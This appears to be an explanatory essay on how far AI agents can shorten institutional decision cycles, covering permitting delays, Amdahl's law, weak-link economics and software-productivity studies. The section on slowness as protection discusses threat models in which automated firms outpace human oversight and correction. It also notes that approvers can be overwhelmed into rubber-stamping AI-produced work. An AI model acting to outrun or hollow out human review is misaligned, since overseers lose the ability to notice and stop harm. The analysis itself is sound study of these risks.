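# Whether AI Will Speed Up Institutional Decisions, and Which Delays Will Last

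## What a decision cycle is and why its length matters

A decision cycle is the sequence in which an organization notices a matter, decides what to do, acts, and sees the result. In companies, courts and government offices, this often takes months or years. AI agents, which use tools and accounts to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can now do some of this work. Some people expect them to turn months of process into minutes. Others expect approvals, construction, legal process and human trust to keep action in the physical world slow. How fast decisions become matters for economic growth, public services and safety. When an organization does harm, the length of its decision cycle affects how much time other people have to notice the harm and stop it.

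### Where the months go in one building project

A developer who wants to put up an apartment building in San Francisco first needs planning approval and then a building permit, for which several city departments check the detailed plans against the codes. *Post-Entitlement Permitting in San Francisco* (2026), by the city's Budget and Legislative Analyst's Office, found that planning approvals took a median of 121 days in the year to November 2025. Housing permits that developers both filed and received between January 2024 and August 2025 took a median of 114 days more. A higher figure of 280 days includes older applications, which developers often filed before planning approval was complete. Both medians leave out applications still pending, some of which date back to 2017.

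Construction comes next, and it takes longer than either approval. *The High Cost of Producing Multifamily Housing in California* (Ward and Schlake, 2025), a RAND study, compared privately financed apartment projects in three states. The California projects took about 49 months on average, with 27.9 months before construction and 21.0 months of building. The Texas projects averaged 27 months in total.

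Much of the time before construction is waiting time, when a case sits in a queue, rather than working time, when someone or something is working on it. Over all rounds of review, the median San Francisco housing permit spent 30 days with the Department of Building Inspection, 24 with the Planning Department and 14 with the Fire Department. The departments usually review at the same time, so these figures account for only a fraction of the 114 days. The Analyst's Office inferred that applicants may hold the plans for long periods between rounds, but the city does not record who has the file. The waiting is easier to see in single cases. One application reached the Bureau of Urban Forestry in January 2023, and its review there began in July 2024. The Fire Department had the plans for a fire alarm system for a combined 55 days before anyone started working on them.

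The Analyst's Office suggested that the city try AI for the check that an application is complete, which takes a median of 13 days. If AI made that check instant and nothing else changed, the building permit would take about 101 days instead of 114. The path from planning application to finished building, close to 29 months on these rough figures, would shrink by less than 2 percent. Speeding up one step can't save more time than that step takes, a limit that Amdahl's law expresses in computing. Larger savings are possible where AI does more of the review. *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) reported that PlanAssist, a tool that Google DeepMind developed with the UK government, cuts the assessment time for householder applications by up to 58 percent, though assessment is only part of the householder's wait.

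### Latency and throughput

A decision's latency is the time it takes from start to finish. Throughput is the number of decisions an organization completes in a given period. AI can multiply throughput without changing latency.

A hypothetical licensing office has ten reviewers. Each application takes one reviewer five days, and the law then requires 60 days for public comment, so latency is 65 days and the office completes two applications a day. If the office adds 90 AI reviewers that work no faster than the people do, each application still takes 65 days, but the office completes 20 a day. At any moment 1,300 applications are open, up from 130, and neighbors have ten times as many projects to read about and comment on in the same 60 days.

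The example assumes no backlog at the start. If applications had been piling up because there were too few reviewers, the extra capacity would clear the backlog and latency would fall too, though the comment period would still take 60 days.

Higher throughput can also make a step ineffective without removing it. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) discuss software teams in which AI agents write code in parallel and a person must approve each change. Past a certain volume, they argue, the approvers can no longer understand what they approve and rely on proxy signals instead. Every change then has a formally correct approval, but nobody both had the authority to approve it and understood its basis. Measuring latency alone would not reveal this failure.

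### Prior approval and later remedy

A prior approval is permission that someone must obtain before beginning an action. One example is a building permit, which California's code requires before construction. Another is a licence for a nuclear plant. Graham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, reported that AI is already shortening reviews at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A later remedy is a correction, such as a lawsuit or a product recall, that comes only after the action has begun.

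A slow decision delays an action that needs prior approval, but it lets an action continue when the remedy comes only after the action has begun. If a regulator takes two years to review a dangerous plant, the plant stays shut for those two years. If a court takes two years to rule on a plant that is already polluting a river, the pollution continues for two more years unless a judge orders a halt in the meantime.

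What happens when an office fails to answer also matters. Ward and Schlake describe a Texas law that gives local governments 30 days to approve or deny a housing proposal and treats silence as approval, and they recommend that California copy it. Under such a rule, an overloaded office lets projects through unexamined instead of holding them up. A lawsuit can also hold up a project, much as a required prior approval does, if opponents file it early enough. Ward and Schlake note that suits under the California Environmental Quality Act lengthen housing projects considerably, and that the threat of a suit stops many projects from starting.

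Correction time is the time people need to detect a harm, decide what to do, and stop or repair it. Correction is itself a decision cycle, and it runs through regulators, courts and legislatures that have their own queues.

### The argument that slowness protects

Several writers have compared companies and bureaucracies with AI systems, and this comparison has led to an argument about safety. The argument starts from the claim that large organizations can pursue harmful aims even when few of their members want harm. The novelist Charles Stross made this claim in a 2017 keynote in which he called corporations "slow AIs". According to Boing Boing (2017), Stross sees a corporation as a machine that people built to maximize one kind of growth ahead of any moral consideration, a view the writers Ted Chiang and Cory Doctorow share. Stross meant it partly as a jibe at technology billionaires, who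 he thinks project their fear of the businesses they nominally command onto computers.

Organizations act through people, who take time to read, meet, travel and sign. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between three ways of exceeding human intelligence: thinking faster, combining many minds, and thinking better. Companies come closest to the second. By hiring, a company can raise its throughput far above that of any person, but its latency cannot fall below that of the slowest person whose step it needs. An AI system could combine high throughput with low latency.

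The argument continues that slow action gives the press, courts, regulators and voters time to respond. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the related point that the faster AI capabilities grow, the less time the world has to gain experience with failures and put corrective measures in place. In The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025), the law professor Michael Livermore argues that officials who object, judges who block orders and administrators who demand reasons protect against hasty or tyrannical uses of power by slowing the passage from political will to state action. But his account depends more on resistance than on elapsed time. An office could keep its 60-day review and lose most of the review's value if the reviewers were isolated workers who clicked "approve" all day and offered no resistance.

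The last premise is that AI may remove the slow human steps. *The Agentic State* (2025), a white paper on AI agents in government, forecasts that agents will decide ordinary cases and pass only the unusual ones to people, so that "bureaucracy melts away". Competition could push companies the same way. In a scenario from *TASRA* (2023), a survey of risks from AI to whole societies, firms automate to operate faster and prefer to deal with other automated firms because those deals close sooner. Companies that keep human workers fall behind. By the time the boards of the automated firms become uneasy, people can no longer agree on when or how far to slow down.

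If all the premises hold, harmful action speeds up but the response to it may not. The final premise is the most open to doubt. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) gives a reason to expect that AI agents will face much the same organizational difficulties as people in working out who holds the relevant knowledge, who may overrule whom, and who can sign off. Faster work on each task may even add to these difficulties, because people and agents who depend on one another's output must then adjust to changes more often.

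In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) disputes the argument by looking at how societies respond. He examines scenarios in which people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, and objects that these scenarios include only feedbacks that make matters worse. Real societies also produce opposition, and people may mobilize against a technology because of what they expect from it, well before it has done its full damage, which would allow correction to start earlier. But Jedlička relies on historical analogies, which he treats as illustrations. They make opposition likely but don't show that it would come in time.

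### Institutions as information processors

In an older and less alarming version of the comparison with AI, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon regarded markets and business organizations as "vast distributed computers". No one can grasp a whole economy, so people rely on markets and organizations to process much of the information for them. DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, calls markets, bureaucracies and democracies "slow-AI" in this sense. Henry Farrell, in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, adds that such systems have tendencies, such as a drive to expand, without having anything like intentions.

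An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that each of these systems works by simplifying. A price, a census category or an official statistic keeps some facts about the world and discards the rest. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting it. Owners of grain elevators learned to mix good grain with worse until the blend just qualified for a higher grade, at the farmers' expense. The farmers felt robbed, but they struggled to organize against a scheme that looked technical and was hard to explain. In Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated harvests, the central authorities took crops based on the false figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

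Both harms came from institutions that ran at human speed. Slowness did not protect the victims, because the information that would have prompted a correction was obscure in Chicago and false in China. For slowness to protect people, someone outside the institution must also be able to see what is happening during the delay and have the power to act on it.

The essay also bears on how much of a bureaucracy's delay AI could remove. Following Simon, it argues that officials at every level spend much of their effort on conflicting aims, so obedient AI agents would not cure bureaucracy just by passing down the leader's orders accurately, as some advocates of AI in government suppose. An American relief agency of the 1930s, for example, had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately, and no calculation could settle how much of one aim to give up for the other.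 A more capable model would not change that. A leader could still hand such choices to an AI system and get an answer in seconds, but the time saved would come from cutting out other people who used to have a say.

### What delay costs

Delay itself also does harm. While an apartment project waits, the developer pays interest on a loan and property tax on land that earns nothing, and tenants eventually bear part of the cost. Ward and Schlake found that longer timelines are associated with higher costs, and that privately financed apartments in California cost 2.3 times as much per square foot to produce as those in Texas. Time is only one cause of that gap, but closing half of it could lower rents for new California apartments by roughly 15 percent.

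People who claim public benefits wait too, often with less to live on in the meantime. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026) describes AI agents now taking on permits and benefits claims in government services with long queues, paper forms and manual reviews. Gao, in *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier*, calls friction a pillar of democracy but still welcomes machine translation, because language barriers shut citizens out of debates and services. Claimants may well want both a quick decision and a caseworker who is free to respond to their circumstances. Livermore grants that algorithms promise quicker and more consistent decisions on disability benefits, but worries that they may take away that freedom.

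The 55 days in which those fire alarm plans lay unread made nobody safer, but the review that followed could have caught a dangerous fault. Every delay that AI might affect therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the delay will last, and forecasts of fast and slow change disagree about that. The second is whether a lasting delay gives people time to notice a harm and stop it, or holds up the correction while the harm continues.

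## Why speeding up some steps may barely shorten the whole

Forecasts of slow change often rest on a limit that the computer engineer Gene Amdahl described in 1967. Extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run in parallel, so the other parts soon account for most of the running time. For the same reason, an instant completeness check would barely shorten the San Francisco building project.

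### Amdahl's law in a 180-day process

Amdahl's law gives the speedup of a whole process when one part of it becomes faster:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

S is the old total time divided by the new total time, p is the share of the old total taken up by the part that was sped up, and s is how many times faster that part has become. The remaining share, 1 − p, doesn't change. As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and S approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p).

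Suppose an agency needs 180 days to launch a new service. It spends 40 days on drafting, 60 on internal review, 30 on a legally required public notice, and 50 on delivery. Each step starts when the previous one ends.

| | Drafting | Review | Notice | Delivery | Total days | Speedup | Notice and delivery as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 60 | 30 | 50 | 180 | 1 | 44% |
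| Drafting 100 times faster | 0.4 | 60 | 30 | 50 | 140.4 | 1.28 | 57% |
| Review 10 times faster as well | 0.4 | 6 | 30 | 50 | 86.4 | 2.08 | 93% |
| Drafting and review instant | 0 | 0 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 2.25 | 100% |

Drafting 100 times faster saves 39.6 days, and drafting 1,000 times faster would save less than nine hours more. Even if AI drafted and reviewed instantly, the agency would still need 80 days, so the whole process could be at most 2.25 times faster.

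### Baumol's effect

The last column of the table illustrates an effect named after the economist William Baumol. When some activities become much more productive and others don't, the slow ones take up a growing share of the total. Notice and delivery last 80 days throughout, but their share rises from 44 to 93 percent.

Each further day the agency cuts now shortens the process by a larger percentage. Cutting ten days from delivery would have shortened the original process by 5.6 percent, but it shortens the faster one by 11.6 percent. Cutting ten days from the public notice has the same effect, so an agency that has already sped up its paperwork has more reason to press for a shorter notice period.

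For a whole economy, the shares are measured by spending. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) use computers as an example. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. Yet the share of US private business income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3 percent to 3.0 percent. Computing became so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their income on it, even though they use far more.

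### From one process to a whole economy

Economists describe this kind of limit with a production function, a formula for how much an economy makes from its various tasks. The weak-link version is:

Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ − 1)/σ) + … + αₙYₙ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Y is total output, Y₁ to Yₙ are the amounts of each task that people or machines complete, and the α's are weights for how much each task matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, every task is essential, and the scarce tasks limit total output no matter how much of the others gets done. Economists call such tasks weak links. The idea goes back to the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

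Suppose one task, which accounts for a share p of total costs, becomes free and unlimited while all other inputs stay fixed. Output is then multiplied by (1 − p)^(σ/(σ − 1)). If σ is 1/2, the exponent is −1 and output is multiplied by 1/(1 − p), the same ceiling as in Amdahl's law. The two also match for smaller improvements. With σ at 1/2, the production function reduces to Y = 1/(α₁/Y₁ + … + αₙ/Yₙ), and multiplying the amount of one task by s multiplies output by 1/((1 − p) + p/s). Amdahl's law is therefore the case σ = 1/2, with shares of cost in place of shares of time. A lower σ makes the gain smaller than Amdahl's law implies, and a higher one makes it larger. At σ = 1, making a single task free and unlimited would make output infinite.

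*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) estimates that unlimited free software would make the US only about 2 percent richer, because software accounts for about 2 percent of the country's output. That estimate assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1/2. With 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is below 1 percent.

When AI affects a larger share of the economy, the gain depends heavily on σ. If AI became infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of GDP, Jones and Tonetti's model implies that GDP would rise by about 19 percent with σ at 0.3 (they give the figure as 18). GDP would rise by 50 percent with σ at 1/2 and more than triple with σ at 3/4. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports a later version in which AI replaces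 half of all inputs and GDP again rises by 19 percent. That result implies a σ of about 0.2, since at 0.3 GDP would rise by 35 percent.

Jones and Tonetti base their choice of 0.3 for σ on studies of how easily machines replace workers, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. In their model, those estimates are upper limits for σ. The static figures probably understate the eventual gain because they leave out workers moving from the automated tasks to the scarce ones and firms investing their extra income.

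### What Jones and Tonetti found

Jones and Tonetti measured the effects of earlier automation to forecast those of AI. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in several parts of the US economy and estimate, decade by decade, how far machines had taken over each one. They combined these estimates with official productivity data to calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never spread to new tasks.

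Improving the machines that do some tasks soon stops helping much, because the remaining tasks limit output. If private businesses had not used machines on more tasks, they would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. Productivity growth here means growth in output beyond what additional capital and labor explain.

The 87 percent is a lower bound under the paper's assumptions, but it's sensitive to them. It falls to 57 percent with σ at 0.1 and rises to 134 percent, more than all the growth that occurred, with σ at 0.5. It also depends a good deal on ChatGPT's estimate of how fast automation proceeded. If the pace had been half that estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people in yearly productivity growth would drop from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in that case, and they mark the March 2026 version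 of the paper as preliminary.

The projections assume that automation speeds up research, which improves machines and leads to more automation. In one calibration, machines continue to improve at the pace typical of private business. Growth then rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than under constant growth. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and then explodes, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always perform some essential tasks. Infinite income marks the point where nothing in the model restrains growth any longer, and isn't a literal prediction. By May 2026, Jones had raised the fast case to 13 percent growth by 2040.

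Both calibrations use σ = 0.3, so weak links are equally hard to substitute for in each. The difference between 2.5 percent growth and explosive growth comes mainly from how fast machines are assumed to improve, so someone can accept the weak-link argument and still expect very fast change.

### Whether the slow steps are essential

In the 180-day example, nobody can receive the service without delivery, but the public notice is essential only because a law requires it. A legislature could shorten the notice or exempt the agency, though the notice may still matter a great deal to the people it warns. The term "bottleneck" does not distinguish between steps kept in place by physics, by statute or by habit.

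Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks. New methods can replace old ones, as when farmers went from tilling by hand to using an ox and then a GPS-guided tractor, but someone or something must still till the soil. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

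A post on the blog Bayesian Investor disagrees, predicting that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires, mainly because general-purpose robots will arrive around then. It expects growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040, and σ to stop mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor. The conclusion about σ doesn't follow, because the post also expects other limits, such as energy, to remain after 2030. If energy is scarce and hard to replace, a low σ still holds output back. The forecast also extends a trend in cognitive tasks to physical ones, but very rapid progress on the former doesn't by itself show when robots will be able to rewire a house.

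In a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, sufficient computing power eventually automates all the work that growth needs. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes one assumption, so that physical tasks need far more computing than cognitive ones. This follows Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines struggle with movement and perception that people find easy. If a physical task needs infinite computing, people do it forever. In Bara's numerical example, AI takes over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. The gap of about 80 years comes from his assumption that an hour of physical work needs ten million times as much computing, and the example does not establish how large the real difference is.

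Another objection to Jones and Tonetti's model is that a single stock of ideas makes machines better at every task in a fixed pattern. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that companies would instead aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the payoff is highest. The essay also proposes counting AI agents as a separate workforce that investment can enlarge, since a shortage of human labor is the main thing slowing growth in the model. It concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building models that include them.

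*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes one such model, by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. That result agrees with Jones and Tonetti's own fast calibration. The objection is strongest for technical bottlenecks, because research can find a faster way to install equipment but can't shorten a 30-day notice period.

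### Running steps side by side and redesigning the work

Applying Amdahl's law to the agency assumes that the steps run in sequence. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which discusses AI in hardware design, points out that real workflows don't. How long they take depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before it, and on whether people and equipment are available when a step is ready to start.

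If the agency ran its public notice alongside internal review, the original process would take 150 days instead of 180, without AI. With the faster drafting and review, it would take 80.4 days. The 30-day notice would then take longer than the six-day review, so speeding up the review further would save no time.

The agency could get below the 80-day floor without shortening the notice period by starting delivery as soon as the review ended and running the notice period at the same time. This would cut the total to 56.4 days. But the public's comments would then arrive after work had begun, so they would serve more as a later remedy than as a check before the action.

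Adding more AI agents does little to speed up work whose steps must be done in order. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compared how long single language models and teams of them took to finish the same work. When most steps depended on earlier ones, larger teams were essentially no faster. Even on highly parallel tasks, the speedup stayed well below the Amdahl limit, the theoretical maximum given the share of work that can be done in parallel. The researchers had divided up the work in advance, so teams that had to divide it themselves might take even longer.

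Redesign can also make the early gains from automation a poor guide to later ones. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, starts from the fact that doing one task often makes a worker better at related ones. An official who drafts rules, for example, may learn what to look for when reviewing them. Automating the first few related tasks may therefore achieve little, because workers still do some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks brings a larger gain, since workers no longer need the practice. This result is theoretical, but it is a reason not to assume that full automation would save little just because partial automation did.

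### When the last human step goes

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's reasoning to the human effort that AI-assisted work requires. It treats a project as a long series of small decisions. In some of them, the AI system can't infer what the person wants, so the person must specify it. Someone must also check the output and correct mistakes. As long as a fixed fraction of decisions needs such attention, a project twice as large takes twice as much human effort. A more capable system lowers the effort per decision, but the total still grows in proportion to the project's size. It stops growing only when no decision needs human attention.

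Speeding up review increases throughput more than it reduces latency. In the 180-day example, suppose that review consists entirely of one reviewer's work, so the reviewer completes four cases in 240 working days. If AI does 90 percent of that work, the reviewer completes 40 cases in the same time, and at 99 percent, 400. Going from 90 to 99 percent shortens each case by only 5.4 days, and the total still exceeds 80 days. Once AI does all the work, the number of reviewers no longer limits the number of cases, but notice and delivery still take 80 days. Liang connects this kind of gain with Gustafson's law, a 1988 counterpoint to Amdahl's law. Under Gustafson's law, people use additional computing power to take on more work instead of finishing a fixed amount sooner.

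Liang thinks the sudden change at zero is the prediction most likely to be wrong. A single high-level instruction may settle many later decisions, and an agent that learns during a project may need less guidance over time. In either case, human effort would grow more slowly than the project. His simulations don't test this, since they only work out the consequences of his assumptions.

Jones and Tonetti find a similar break for the whole economy between automating nearly every task and automating all of them. If people must always do 5 percent of tasks and machines become infinitely productive at the rest, output rises about 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at their remaining tasks. If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes. In the slow calibration, growth shows no visible difference for the next 75 years whether people permanently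 keep 3 percent of tasks or none, so we can't tell from steady growth today whether people will always have to do some tasks.

### Slow benefits and fast harms

Although weak links delay the benefits of AI, Jones argues that they may speed up its risks. A large gain requires improving nearly every link in a chain, but breaking one link may be enough to do great damage. His example is a bad actor who uses an AI system with superhuman skill at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

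In the production function, cutting back a task can reduce output far more than making the task unlimited would raise it. With σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3, making a task with a 2 percent share of costs free and unlimited adds less than 1 percent to output. Cutting the same task to a tenth of its usual amount, with everything else held fixed, reduces output by about half. With σ at 0.5, the gain is 2 percent and the loss is 15 percent. Actual losses would probably be smaller, because real economies have stockpiles and backup systems and people improvise, but they could still far exceed the gain from improving the same task.

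Attackers also have weak links. Someone who wants to spread a dangerous virus must still produce it in a laboratory, where physical work takes time. But someone who breaks into a bank's computers needs neither a public notice nor 50 days of delivery, and AI may speed up almost every step. In Liang's model, AI also accelerates the use of existing knowledge much more than the discovery of new knowledge. If that is right, the harms that speed up most are those that use a known method and are carried out on a computer.

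## How much AI has sped up work so far

If tasks are as hard to substitute for as Jones and Tonetti think, AI should greatly speed up individual tasks but raise organizations' finished output much less. Software development is the best place to check this, because developers adopted AI early and their tools record almost every step of the work.

Studies of AI at work measure three things: the time a person takes on one task, the output per person in a week or a month, and the finished output that reaches the people an organization serves, such as released software, issued permits or settled claims. A developer who halves the time on each task may complete more tasks a week without customers getting the next version any sooner. In *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, the software consultant Shore (2026) warns against treating even delivery speed as productivity, because a team can move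 faster in the wrong direction.

### Trials of single tasks

In a 2023 experiment described by Quartz, developers using GitHub Copilot completed a programming task 55.8 percent faster than a control group. Later trials with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company found that weekly output rose by 26 percent. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites a review that puts most measured gains at 15 to 50 percent, in work that includes writing, customer support, consulting and law. Most of these trials tested chatbots or autocomplete, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do.

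METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got the opposite result in early 2025. In its study, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks (a figure from the blogger Dubach) from their own open-source projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent, but they believed AI had made them 20 percent faster.

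METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had been in the original trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took an estimated 4 percent less. The interval for the returning developers runs from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more, and the interval for the new recruits runs from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both include zero, so the data don't rule out that AI had no effect.

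METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the trial measured, because developers' reluctance to work without AI kept out many of the tasks and people with the most to gain from it. The trial required developers to do about half of their tasks without AI, and a growing share refused to take part because of this. Of the participants, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. The recorded times were also less reliable, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

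*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a forum post by TFD (2026), roughly estimates how much the missing tasks and developers matter. The speedup was 6 percent across the whole sample and 12 percent on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save them at least an hour. If half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing, and they resembled the most favorable cases in the data, the overall speedup would be about 20 percent. No analysis can measure the speedup on tasks that nobody submitted, but those tasks would have to be unlike almost anything METR recorded for AI to have doubled these developers' speed.

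METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem. All participants worked on the same task, making a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly gave them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, so the pilot measures the improvement from one model to the other, not the total effect of AI. METR counted only active human hours, so the speedup may not apply to the total time until the result was ready.

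### Speed and value

In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI helped them. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. One reason for the gap is that AI leads people to take on tasks that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher may spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, even though they don't need it much.

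Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew that developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change.

In an office, too, speed could increase more than value. An official who can produce a briefing in minutes may write more briefings, leaving colleagues with more to read before they can decide.

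### From writing code to releasing software

Demirer and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on finished output. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and collaborating on code, and combined the public record with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools.

A developer on GitHub writes lines of code in files and saves a set of related changes as a commit. The developer then opens a pull request to ask other people to review the changes and merge them into the project's repository. When a version is ready for users, someone publishes it as a release.

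The study covers three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents, such as Claude Code running on the developer's own machine, write and edit code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work alone on an assignment and open a pull request when they finish.

People may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier. Using the earlier year kept out developers who were secretly using AI already. The economists then compared how each developer's output changed from their own average over the preceding weeks.

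The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column shows the sum of the three effects as a multiple of output without AI.

| | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3 times |
| Files | 51% | 187% | 52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5 times |
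| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | no estimate | 1.3 times |

The combined figures add up estimates from different groups of developers, some from 2022 and some from 2025, so 17.3 is not the measured output of any one group. Autonomous agents can't publish releases themselves, and the study includes no separate estimate of how much they contribute to releases. But the gap is just as clear for supervised agents alone, which raised lines of code by 741 percent and releases by 20 percent.

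Releases rose 29 percent among people who adopted Claude Code, while the estimated increases for GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex are close to zero. Either Claude Code was better or it attracted developers who were better placed to benefit, and it's impossible to tell which from the study.

To check that the matching worked, Demirer and colleagues applied it to two tools without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different machines, was associated with a lasting rise of about 23 percent. Docker may make developers more productive, or developers may adopt tools when they are busy. Even if the second explanation accounted for the whole 23 percent, most of the 109 percent rise in commits with supervised agents would remain.

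Demirer and colleagues also examined new apps in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and on SourceForge, a software download site. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores but little on SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. If users need time, their attention is another weak link, which faster programming does not fix.

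### Whether weak links explain the gap

In Demirer and colleagues' model, each stage combines the work arriving from the stage before with effort at the stage itself. If the earlier stage multiplies its output by A and effort at the present stage stays fixed, output at the present stage is multiplied by:

(θA^((σ − 1)/σ) + 1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here θ measures how strongly the stage's output depends on the work arriving from the stage before, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between that work and the effort at the stage. A σ of 0.25, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, fits the GitHub data. With σ that low, and assuming θ is one half, doubling the incoming code raises the stage's output by 21 percent. Either ten times as much code or an unlimited amount raises it by 26 percent.

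Two testable predictions follow from the weak-link argument. Gains should shrink as work passes through stages where people's productivity hasn't changed, and a tool that helps at a later stage should lose less of its effect before release. Autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, increases lines of code by 228 percent but releases by 10 percent. Autonomous agents open pull requests themselves, and they increase the number of pull requests more than the number of commits.

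Other explanations could account for part of the pattern. AI tends to write longer code for the same function, which inflates line counts, but that doesn't easily explain why commits rose five times as much as releases with supervised agents. Each release may also contain more changes than before, in which case counting releases understates the gain. Code also takes time to reach users, and the effect on releases built up gradually after adoption, so some of the gap may close later.

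Demirer and colleagues infer the human bottleneck from weekly counts at each stage, which don't show how long any change waited for a reviewer. Their result therefore measures throughput. For a developer who used to publish a release every ten weeks, 1.3 times as many releases means one about every eight weeks. The time between a user reporting a fault and receiving the repair could have fallen by more than that, or not at all.

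More code may also make the later stages harder. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) examined two groups of software projects, divided by their earlier use of AI, before and after they adopted coding agents. Commits rose by 36 percent in one group and by a statistically insignificant 3 percent in the other. In both, a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by more than a third. Reviewers of such code must spend more time on each change or understand less of it.

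Demirer and colleagues' data leave out most software that companies write for their own use, and they measure quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. Software is also the field where generative AI has advanced furthest, so the results may not apply to a planning office or a court. The results are also somewhat dated, because the developers in the study adopted their tools no later than December 2025. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Newer models have probably increased the amount of code further, but the study can't show whether software releases also increased.

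### Anthropic's work on its own models

Anthropic, whose developers use the company's own strongest models, reports much larger figures. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports that, according to the company's October 2026 securities filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

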